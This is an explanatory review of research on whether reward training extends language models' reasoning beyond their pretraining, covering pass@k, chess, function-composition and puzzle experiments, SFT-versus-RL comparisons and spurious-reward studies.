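A pass@k curve shows what a model can solve within a given number of attempts at particular settings. It can't show that a solution is impossible, and the sampling settings can exclude solutions the model could otherwise produce. In theory, a model gives every text some probability, but Yue and colleagues followed common practice and sampled each token only from the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability. This filter would almost always exclude a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, however many attempts they made.

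Pass@k also counts solved problems regardless of the method used. If training replaces a clumsy method with an elegant one on a problem that the base model could already solve, the score stays the same.

Together, these experiments suggest that reward training mostly makes models reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. It also enables them to solve some new problems, though the evidence for this is clearer in puzzles and programming than in mathematics. Models often lose the ability to solve other problems in the process.

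Even if reward training can't take a model beyond what its base model can already solve, it could still teach reasoning better than human demonstrations do. Pretraining draws on the writing of a vast number of people, and a base model sampled a thousand times can combine what it has learned into solutions that no one has written down. The curves that compare a base model with its reward-trained copy also don't measure how well a copy trained on human solutions would do. In the ten-problem example, if such a copy solved 40% of the problems in one attempt, reward training would still be the better method at 72%, even though the base model reaches 92% with 256 attempts.

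## Evidence from small models whose training data are fully known

Even if a reward-trained model solves a problem that its base model failed 1,000 times, the method could have come from the pretraining text. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read, so nobody can list the ways of reasoning that text contains. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) attribute much of the disagreement about whether reward training extends a model's abilities to this uncertainty.

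Researchers use two methods to separate what a model learns from reinforcement learning from what it learned in pretraining. Some train small models from scratch on data they chose themselves, which gives them full control over the data but produces weak models. Others take an existing model and invent a task that can't have appeared in its pretraining data. Those models are stronger, but they may have already learned something similar to the new task.

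### Chess from pretraining to reward

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced the usual language-model training pipeline in chess. Their models have 5 million to 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check. In pretraining, the models learned to continue human games from Lichess. The team removed every game that contained a position used in the later puzzles, so the models can't have memorised the solutions.

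Human games contain moves but no reasoning, so the team had to generate reasoning for the fine-tuning stage. For each puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated eight first moves and several continuations from each. The team merged continuations that began the same way into a tree, then wrote the tree out branch by branch. This text, made entirely of chess moves, served as the chain of thought, and the continuation that a chess engine rated best served as the answer. The demonstrations therefore taught the models to compare lines of play before choosing one, but those lines came from a similar model.

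In the last stage, the model played its side of a puzzle while the environment supplied the opponent's replies. It scored 1 if every move matched the puzzle's only solution and 0 otherwise. The team used the GRPO algorithm with eight attempts per puzzle, then tested the model on 1,480 other puzzles in five bands of difficulty.

### What reward did to each move

A chess position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every one before and after reward training, averaging over 128 sampled chains of thought. They sorted the changes into several categories and concentrated on three:

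- Amplification: the right move was already among the model's three most probable moves, stayed there and became more probable.
- Tail discovery: the right move had a probability below 5% and was outside the top three, and training brought it into the top three.
- Wrong-mode amplification: the right move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model had preferred became more probable.

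On easy puzzles, amplification was the main effect. On harder ones, reward training more often brought out good moves that had been nearly absent, but it also entrenched bad ones more often. In one puzzle from the hardest band, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves but left the right move unlikely. Over 750 steps of reward training, the right move became the most likely, though a different wrong move also kept a large share of the probability.

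Rewarding right answers also strengthens wrong moves. A likely reason is that 70% of the training puzzles came from the two easiest difficulty bands. The model applies habits rewarded on those puzzles to hard positions too, where it rarely succeeds and so gets little correction.

The 5% threshold for "discovery" is high. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, and the threshold is 500 times the probability that AlphaGo's imitation policy gave move 37. Much of this "discovery" is therefore sharpening by the definition used so far. But the probabilities multiply over a whole puzzle. A solution that needs three moves at 4% each would appear about once in 15,600 attempts, so raising all three probabilities could make a practically unsolvable puzzle solvable.

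Shen and colleagues also tested whether reward training merely sharpens the fine-tuned policy, as power sampling does, with the same power α in every position. If so, plotting the moves' log probabilities under the reward-trained policy against those under the fine-tuned policy, with both centred for each position, would give one straight line with slope α.

For a model with 50 million parameters, the best-fitting line after 750 steps had a slope of 1.13, which means some sharpening on average. The line accounted for 56% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.56$), and the slope differed a lot between positions. Even this moderate fit overstates how well sharpening explains the change, because an unchanged policy would fit perfectly, with a slope of 1. On a second measure, which covers only the change, raising the old policy's probabilities to the best single power, 1.35, removed only 17% of the divergence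 between the old and new policies.

Most of the change that reward training made to this model was therefore not uniform sharpening. It could still be sharpening in the broader sense, because the optimum under reward multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, which isn't the same as raising all probabilities to a single power either.

Single-attempt accuracy kept rising during reinforcement learning, but pass@16 rose clearly only for the model with 20 million parameters. For larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell, and extra pretraining often raised it more than the same amount of compute spent on reinforcement learning. This agrees with the results of Yue and colleagues. The three categories suggest that this happened because training helped the models find new moves on some puzzles but reinforced their mistakes on others.

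Because the chains of thought are trees of moves, the team could also measure how the models searched. In the two models they examined, with 20 and 50 million parameters, reward training made the search wider but not deeper. The models considered more alternatives, proposed better moves for both sides, and more often chose the best candidate they had considered, but they still rarely found continuations that needed more than five moves. They also followed the demonstrations' branch-by-branch layout less closely and returned to earlier lines more often, though nobody has shown that this helped.

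### How pretraining affects the gain from reward

Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, the results on medium-hard puzzles followed a simple rule:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, $C$ is the computing used for reward training and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The first term depends on $L$, the pretraining loss on human games the model hadn't seen. The second adds $g$ points for every tenfold increase in $C$, and $g$ grows mainly with the amount of pretraining data $T$ and slightly with the number of parameters $N$.

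At the highest reference level of computing used for reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the final result was −0.99, so models that had predicted human moves better almost always solved more puzzles. When the researchers predicted each run's result from the other runs, the typical error was about two percentage points. When they predicted the largest model's result from smaller models only, the error was about five percentage points.

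The straight line can't continue forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Only the runs of the 20-million-parameter models lasted long enough to estimate where they would level off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for the models with better pretraining, although size, puzzles and reward were the same.

In these runs, reward training worked better after more imitation of human games. The best share of the budget for reward training also grew with the budget, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million under the fitted rule. But the runs only compared larger and smaller amounts of human games, so they don't show whether another source would work better. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without human games.

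To see whether the rule holds for text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of mathematical and other text. They saved 14 versions along the way and gave each the same fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reward training. Again, versions with lower pretraining loss had better final results, and those with more pretraining improved faster. They studied only one run at one model size and reported only single-attempt accuracy. The results extend the scaling rule to written mathematics, but not the finding about nearly absent moves, because testing that requires a list of possible next steps, which written solutions don't have.

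### Combining functions the model already knows

A model that can do every step of a solution can still fail to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) count learning to combine them as a new skill, which they define as a way of reasoning that uses existing abilities together to solve problems the model couldn't solve before.

The researchers wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbours, turning "aabbc" into "abc". Another reverses the string, so applying both gives "cba". The researchers first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and had it write out how each function acted on various inputs. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

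In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. One copy practised on single functions with an outcome reward and reached about 90% accuracy on them, but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Another copy practised on pairs and reached 64% on new pairs and 27% on chains of three functions. This practice also raised accuracy on chains of four from about 1% to 15%. The test combinations used functions left out of the second stage, so the model can't have memorised those combinations.

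A third copy trained on the same pairs by repeated fine-tuning on its own correct attempts. It reached only 15% on new pairs and never passed 2.6% on chains of three. As in STaR, this copy imitated attempts that a checker had approved, so it depended on the reward just as the reinforcement learning copy did. The large gap between them therefore isn't a comparison between reward and human examples. Unlike the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also makes wrong attempts less probable and updates the model after each small batch.

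On hard problems that chained five functions, the reward-trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, instead of reversing as in the crossing curves. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no new abilities partly because they used problems that the base models could already solve given many attempts.

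The learned habit also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target (for example, making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 as 95 + 18 − 14). A model fine-tuned on the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles, and 35% after reward training on the letter functions alone. The same reward training did not help a model that hadn't learned the Countdown basics.

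Before reward training, more than half of Llama's failures on chains of three functions came from ignoring the combination, for instance by applying just one of the functions. Afterwards, this mistake disappeared and most failures were errors within a single function. Llama must have seen nested function calls in its pretraining code, but the initial fine-tuning had trained it only on single functions. Reward training may therefore have partly undone a habit that fine-tuning had caused.

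Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, got a very different result with programs built from 119 basic operations on coloured grids. After fine-tuning on one-operation programs, GRPO produced no working two-operation programs. Fine-tuning on 250 two-operation programs that no single operation could replace raised pass@64 on new programs of that kind from 0% to 33.6%. This criterion excludes, for example, two mirror flips that amount to a half turn. GRPO then raised pass@64 by about 2 points, but it did not improve results at 256 or more attempts or enable the model to write deeper programs.

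Different starting success rates may explain much of the conflict. Yuan's model already solved about 5% of chains of three functions before it practised combining them, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reward. Ma and Anand's model initially solved no two-operation programs, so GRPO had no correct answers to reward. But the starting rate doesn't explain why their models didn't learn to solve deeper programs even after learning two-operation programs from examples.

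Reinforcement learning can also improve a model by teaching it which method to use on each problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model an unfamiliar arithmetic. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards the second. Models fine-tuned on one method, or on both at random, all scored about 80%. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model that knew both methods scored above 95%, because it learned which to use on each kind. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, and no new method appeared in any run.

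### A long plateau, then success

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to use reward to train a model on problems it never solves. They started from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, then turned it into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

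Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each. Across 100 puzzles, that is 12,800 failures, so its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, so the researchers began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 1%, but the model was now producing some. The researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions.

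The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, or some 350,000 attempts, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call such sudden improvement after a long period of apparently fruitless training "grokking". Odds that grow gradually also produce a curve of this shape, as in the example of the rare method B, so the jump alone doesn't show that the model had a sudden insight.

The model went from no solutions in thousands of attempts to solving almost all the puzzles, which is strong evidence of discovery without demonstrations. But the outcome reward alone wasn't enough. Training also needed a checker that could recognise partial progress, which is available in programming but not in most of mathematics. The model may also have already been familiar with the parts of the solution, since the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science, even though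 the language was new.

The recipe failed on a harder family from the same game, where partial credit rose a little but complete solutions stayed at zero. The effect of practice on related puzzles was unpredictable. Training first on another pattern-matching family led to success on the colour-sequence puzzles, but training first on a similarly difficult family about reading colours as binary numbers didn't help much.

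In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues rewarded the model for writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising separate skills, such as handling gravity or a moving container, it solved 60% to 70% of problems in several new combinations of those skills, up from almost none. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because a program can join two modules without a new idea. Their model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different approach, such as recognising starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

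### Varying every stage of training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic stories. Each story is built on a hidden network of interdependent quantities, and the number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. The researchers could set the same problem in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as right only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

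Researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it on problems of different difficulty. On test problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On test problems with more than 10 operations, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised both pass@1 and pass@128, even when the test problems had 15 to 20. Training on easier problems, or on problems with 17 to 20 operations, helped much less. The most useful training problems were those the model usually fails but sometimes solves, which the researchers call the edge of competence.

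Another experiment varied how often one story setting appeared in the model's pretraining data. The data included hard problems in a familiar setting but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in a rare one. When the rare setting made up none or 0.1% of the data, reward training couldn't extend the model's skill to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in that setting.

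The study also compares imitation and reward training on nearly equal terms. Starting from the same pretrained model, the researchers divided a fixed amount of computing between further imitation of worked solutions (mid-training) and reward training, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems in that range, models trained by imitation alone, or with a little reward training added, did better than models trained mostly by reward. On harder problems with 15 to 20 operations, a little imitation followed by a lot of reward training did best, and it also beat reward training alone.

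Copying examples worked best on the kind of problem they covered, and training with reward worked best on problems beyond it. This is the comparison needed to assess the argument for reward, except that a program wrote the examples. They were complete and correct, without the gaps of published human solutions or the false starts of real human thinking, yet reward still added something that copying them couldn't.

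### What counts as new

The four main studies set different tests for novelty, and some are much harder to pass than others.

| Study | Starting model | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Trained from scratch on human chess games | A right move with a probability below 5% enters the top three |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taught 25 functions | Solving unseen combinations of known functions |
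| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | Trained from scratch on arithmetic stories | Higher pass@128 on problems longer than any in pretraining |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mastering puzzles that the model never solved in 128 attempts |

The strictest test is whether training enables a model to do something it almost never did before. The results on Sun's puzzles meet this test most clearly, and those on the longer problems in the Yuan and Zhang studies come close. In all of these cases, the model already had the component skills, or probably did, and training taught it to combine them. None of the experiments shows that training with rewards taught a model a basic operation it lacked.

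Recombining known skills is a smaller achievement than inventing a new way of thinking, but the difference may matter less than it seems, because many good proofs use only known steps in an order nobody had tried. The harder question is how far a model can extend these combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this in the arithmetic game Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree. Reward-trained models could handle more numbers and tree shapes they hadn't practised. But they learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed unreliable even compared with others of the same depth.

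### From small models to large ones

Small models give better evidence about what reward training can do than about what it can't. If a model with 100 million parameters learns to solve problems longer than any in its training data, then reward training can extend a model's abilities beyond that data, and it would be strange if greater size removed that ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may be due to the small scale of the experiment. The runs in which no new method appeared trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,024 practice problems for at most 1,000 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had about 450 times as many parameters and made millions of attempts.

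A larger model also starts with far more skills to combine. But the same broad pretraining covers more of the standard problems, so researchers who test it on those will mostly see sharpening. Both effects follow from the idea of an edge of competence, which moves outwards as models improve. They could explain why the evidence for discovery is clearer in invented puzzles than in competition mathematics.

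There is some direct evidence that larger models can also learn to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes reward training on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three such problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they can't show whether the untrained models would have succeeded given hundreds of attempts.

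Shen and colleagues warn against using their proportions or scaling rates to predict how language models behave, since chess has a tiny vocabulary, can be checked exactly and requires no knowledge of the world. The same caution applies to the 1% threshold in the arithmetic stories. One percent of a pretraining set of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, while 1% of DeepSeek's would be 148 billion, and nobody knows whether a large model needs the same share, the same amount or much less than either.

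## Evidence from changing the examples, the starting model or the reward

The experiments on invented tasks suggest that imitation gives a model skills and habits, and that reward selects the ones that lead to right answers. Researchers can test this on ordinary language models by changing one part of the training and keeping the rest as similar as they can.

### Training the same model both ways

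In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave two tasks to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. In a navigation task, it had to follow written directions through city streets.

The test rules differed from the training rules. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation training used compass directions, and the test used left and right. The prompt always stated the current rules. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples, then either gave it more examples or switched to reward training, using the same amount of computing for each.

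| Success under the new rules | Before | After more examples | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More examples made every score worse and reward training made every score better, but the losses are more striking than the gains. In the card game, reward training added only three or four points, and it also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. In a separate comparison on the text version, the model gained 6.0 points under the new rules with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 with a single round.

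Reward training also needed some imitation first. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model rambled and the checker couldn't find an answer to score. Reward training couldn't fix a copy of the model that had already overfitted to one set of rules, either.

The collapse after more examples may happen because models learn to ignore instructions that never vary during training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In a further test, the prompt told the fine-tuned models to type 1 for up, 2 for down and so on, but the scoring accepted only the words used in training. The models mostly did about as well as they had under the original instructions, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the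 new instructions.

When Lin and colleagues replaced the direction words with random words in each example, the models learned to follow new instructions. Adding chains of thought also helped them solve larger puzzles than any they had trained on. With both changes, imitation training matched or beat reward training. But the chains came from a model that the researchers had trained by reward on the same tasks, so the imitating models were learning from reasoning that reward training had produced.

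*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks to the data, and tries to close the gap in models that read images by filtering their fine-tuning examples. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the imitation loss instead. Suppose a model earned a reward of 1 for producing the demonstrator's token $y^*$ and 0 for any other. Reward training would then follow the gradient $\nabla\pi(y^*)$, the direction that raises the token's probability fastest. Imitation follows

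$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*) = \frac{\nabla\pi(y^*)}{\pi(y^*)},$$

which is the same direction divided by the token's probability. A token to which the model gave 1% therefore gets a push 100 times as strong as it would under that reward. Multiplying each token's loss by its probability cancels the division, and this one-line change improved results in mathematics and programming. It presumably has a cost, since some of the unexpected tokens it plays down are what the model most needs to learn.

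### What a useful example contains

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the same base models on four sets of examples. The main set had 20,480 mathematics problems with correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The second set kept only the final write-up of each solution, without the thinking before it. The third contained long chains of thought about the number puzzle Countdown. The fourth used NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems and solutions.

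| Examples given to Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| NuminaMath | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% |
| Mathematics, write-up only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% |
| Countdown, with thinking | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| Mathematics, with thinking | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% |

The two mathematics sets have the same problems and the same write-ups, so the thinking accounts for the difference between 17.0% and 66.0% on AIME. This is good evidence for the first premise of DeepSeek's argument, that finished solutions leave out much of what a learner needs. Some of the gain may come from the extra length alone.

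However, the result weakens the conclusion that only reward can fill the gap, because plain imitation filled it very well once the examples included the thinking. The skill also carried over from mathematics to programming. Performance outside mathematics often fell at first and recovered only with longer training, and Ren and colleagues suspect that earlier studies stopped during the dip. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 61.7% on AIME after eight passes over 2,500 examples and 48.0% after one pass over 20,000.

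NuminaMath differs from the other sets in quality as well as in source, so its low scores don't show that human reasoning makes poor training material.

### How many different solutions survive

Accuracy doesn't show how many ways a model can solve a problem. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 solutions per problem from several models and grouped those with similar wording. On AIME 2025, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters produced on average 4.4 distinct correct solutions and 97 distinct wrong ones. A reward-trained version produced 2.3 correct and 41 wrong. A version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning produced 14.4 correct and 67 wrong. Reward training after that fine-tuning reduced these numbers to 7.0 and 16.5.

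Matsutani and colleagues conclude that imitation adds correct solutions, while reward removes wrong ones and some correct ones. Their counts of distinct solutions partly reflect accuracy, since a model that succeeds more often has more correct solutions to sort into groups. That could inflate the gain from imitation, but it can't explain the loss under reward, where the model was correct more often but produced fewer distinct correct solutions. The pattern also has exceptions, such as a programming test on which imitation alone cut the number of distinct wrong solutions from 54 to 8.

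The models came from different teams with different data and amounts of computing, so this isn't a matched test either. A clean test of DeepSeek's argument would train three copies of one base model on the same problems: one on reasoning that people wrote, one on reasoning that a model wrote, and one by reward. There seems to be no such test. Chu's examples had no long chains of thought, Lin's came from a reward-trained model, and Ren's study had no reward-trained copy. The comparison by Zhang, Neubig and Yue on arithmetic stories was closely matched, but a program wrote the demonstrations. Nobody seems to have tested a large set of human-written reasoning, with the false starts left in, under matched conditions.

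### Two models with the same reward

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical reward training to two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was again Countdown. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Before any reward training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing attempts (backtracking) much more often than Llama did. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a small set of examples showing these habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them. When they repeated the reward training, Llama caught up with Qwen.

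Llama did as well after copying only solutions that reached wrong answers as it did after copying correct ones, provided the wrong solutions showed the same habits. After copying examples filled with meaningless tokens to the same length, it scored 30% to 35%, so extra length alone wasn't enough.

These results are evidence against the claim that a model can do no better than the examples it learns from. A model that perfectly copied wrong solutions would score nothing, yet Llama, which had copied habits from such solutions, played well after reward training. When Llama had copied examples of four habits, reward training strengthened checking and backtracking but made working backwards from the target and setting subgoals rarer.

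The habits can also come from pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues found them rare in a sample of 200,000 mathematical documents. They collected documents that did contain them, had a Qwen model rewrite each as a question, some thinking and an answer, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reward training, this Llama also matched Qwen. Another copy, pretrained on the same amount of rewritten text without the habits, improved little, so the rewriting alone did not produce the gain.

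Countdown suits these habits unusually well, since players solve it largely by trying combinations and discarding failures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on mathematics in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They found that Llama-3.2-3B gained very little from reward training alone, but much more when it first had extra mathematical pretraining.

### Reflection before any reward training

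DeepSeek described R1-Zero's "aha moment" as emerging during reward training. Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, and found that it already wrote "aha" and "wait" and rechecked its work. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it included a stage direction for an awkward silence, wrote that it was overthinking and started again. It may have learned to write this way from conversations on the web.

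R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate than those without it. Reflection could still help, because a model may reflect more on problems that are hard for it.

The growth in the length of R1-Zero's solutions is also ambiguous. DeepSeek's version of GRPO divides each solution's update by the solution's length. A wrong solution of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000 tokens, which favours long wrong solutions. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy.

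Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 reward-training runs whose base models almost never wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. "Hmm", "hold on" and similar phrases didn't take its place.

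By contrast, models easily pick up the word from examples. Of 14 models whose base models did not use it, 13 began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of training, the word became about 100 times as common during mid-training, when the data began to include thinking traces. Reward training then more than doubled its frequency.

So reward can make a verbal habit more frequent if the data already contained it, but it very rarely creates one. The 17 runs also show that accuracy can rise a great deal without this habit. Kou and colleagues counted words, so they would have missed any checking that a model did without announcing it. In Gandhi's experiment, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts late in training and just tried one combination after another.

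A reward can also encourage such habits more directly. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues gave models a bonus for taking more intermediate steps and reported that the models began to backtrack and check their work. But they had first fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of reasoning, so the habits may already have been there.

### Rewards with no information in them

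If reinforcement learning works by rewarding good reasoning, a reward unrelated to the right answer should not improve a model's reasoning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. They used the same problems in every run and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1.

| Rule for giving the reward | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|
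| No training | 49.4% |
| Answer is correct | 78.5% |
| Answer matches the starting model's most common answer | 76.5% |
| Answer matches a particular wrong answer | 73.5% |
| Coin toss | 70.8% |
| Answer appears in a box | 63.2% |

Rewarding solutions by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct grading. Under the theory of the optimal policy, it should have produced no gain, because every solution has the same expected reward. The formula therefore multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor and returns the starting model. The improvement must come from something in the algorithm other than the reward.

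Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, the limit on how far GRPO may change a token's probability in one step. Clipping became their main explanation in the 2026 revision of their paper. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%, but a token at 1% reaches its limit at 1.2%. Past the upper limit, positive updates no longer count, but negative ones still do. Random rewards therefore tend to restrict increases in the probability of rare tokens more than common ones, and the model does more of whatever it already did most. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and results in separate runs rose or fell by chance.

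Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output as well, often accurately. The answers with Python were right more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised their share to over 95%. Starting every answer with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without further training.

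The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code in most of its answers, but only 40% of those answers were right, compared with 62% of the rest. Training shifted this model away from code instead of toward it, and about 94% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from code to words. Training seems to have selected between two methods the model already had, as in the example of methods A and B.

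Random and wrong rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and OLMo2 improved substantially only with correct grading. Researchers who test a new reward only on Qwen could therefore credit it with improvements that random rewards would also have produced.

### Memory, prompts and what the reward adds

Another possible explanation is contamination. If Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems, any training that favours its most probable answers could make it produce memorised ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch a model from reasoning to recall. The latter study treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but that criterion alone can't distinguish remembering an answer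 from having learned to work it out.

Shao and colleagues report evidence both for and against contamination as an explanation for these gains. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct grading did clearly better. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points. Contamination would produce this difference, although both tests are small. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which it couldn't have done by only recalling answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards on training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and concluded that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

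The prompt matters as much as the examples, the starting model or the reward. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt format and 69.0% when given only the question. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised accuracy by about 19 points. Karan and Du got 69.0% from the same model by lowering the sampling temperature. The set-ups differ, but the higher scores are all close to the 70.8% from training with random rewards. Much of the gain from random rewards evidently came from ability that the model already had but did not show under the usual test conditions.

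Other large gains can also depend on the prompt used to test the starting model. On an average of five mathematics tests, a smaller Qwen model scored 7.9% with DeepSeek's prompt format and 33.1% with no format. Reward training raised the score to about 40% in both cases, a gain of about 32 points with the format and 7 without it. In Kou's study, the jump from 10.8% to 91.4% also starts from a prompt that suited the base model badly.

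### Where the division of labour breaks down

Gandhi's experiment fits the division well, since examples supplied the habits and reward kept the useful ones. The experiments with random rewards show that a model can also become more selective when the reward is unrelated to right answers. An improvement after reward training is therefore weak evidence that the reward selected the useful habits, unless a control model trained with random rewards improves less.

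Imitating examples can bring out abilities a model already has, as well as teach it new ones. In Ren's study, imitating Countdown examples that contained only simple arithmetic raised the model's AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Those examples can't have taught it competition mathematics, so they must have brought out mathematics it had learned in pretraining, much as reward training does.

Training with reward can also teach a model something new. In the experiments on skill composition, the trained models combined skills in ways that the starting model almost never did. In Chu's card game, training on the final result alone made the model better at reading the cards in the pictures. Distillation makes the division even less clear, because Ren's and Lin's fine-tuned models imitated chains of thought written by other models rather than by people.

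## Evidence from the written reasoning and from faulty rewards

Almost all the evidence so far consists of scores for final answers. A model can get more answers right without reasoning any better, and "better reasoning" has more than one meaning.

In the earlier example of summing the primes below 20, a solution is accurate if it gives 77 as the answer. It is sound only if every step is correct, so a solution that leaves out the 2 and then reaches 77 through an addition error is not sound. It is readable if a person can follow it, which rules out correct working written in a jumble of two languages and private abbreviations. Even a sound, readable solution may have played no part in producing the answer, since a model that memorized 77 during pretraining could still write a flawless derivation.

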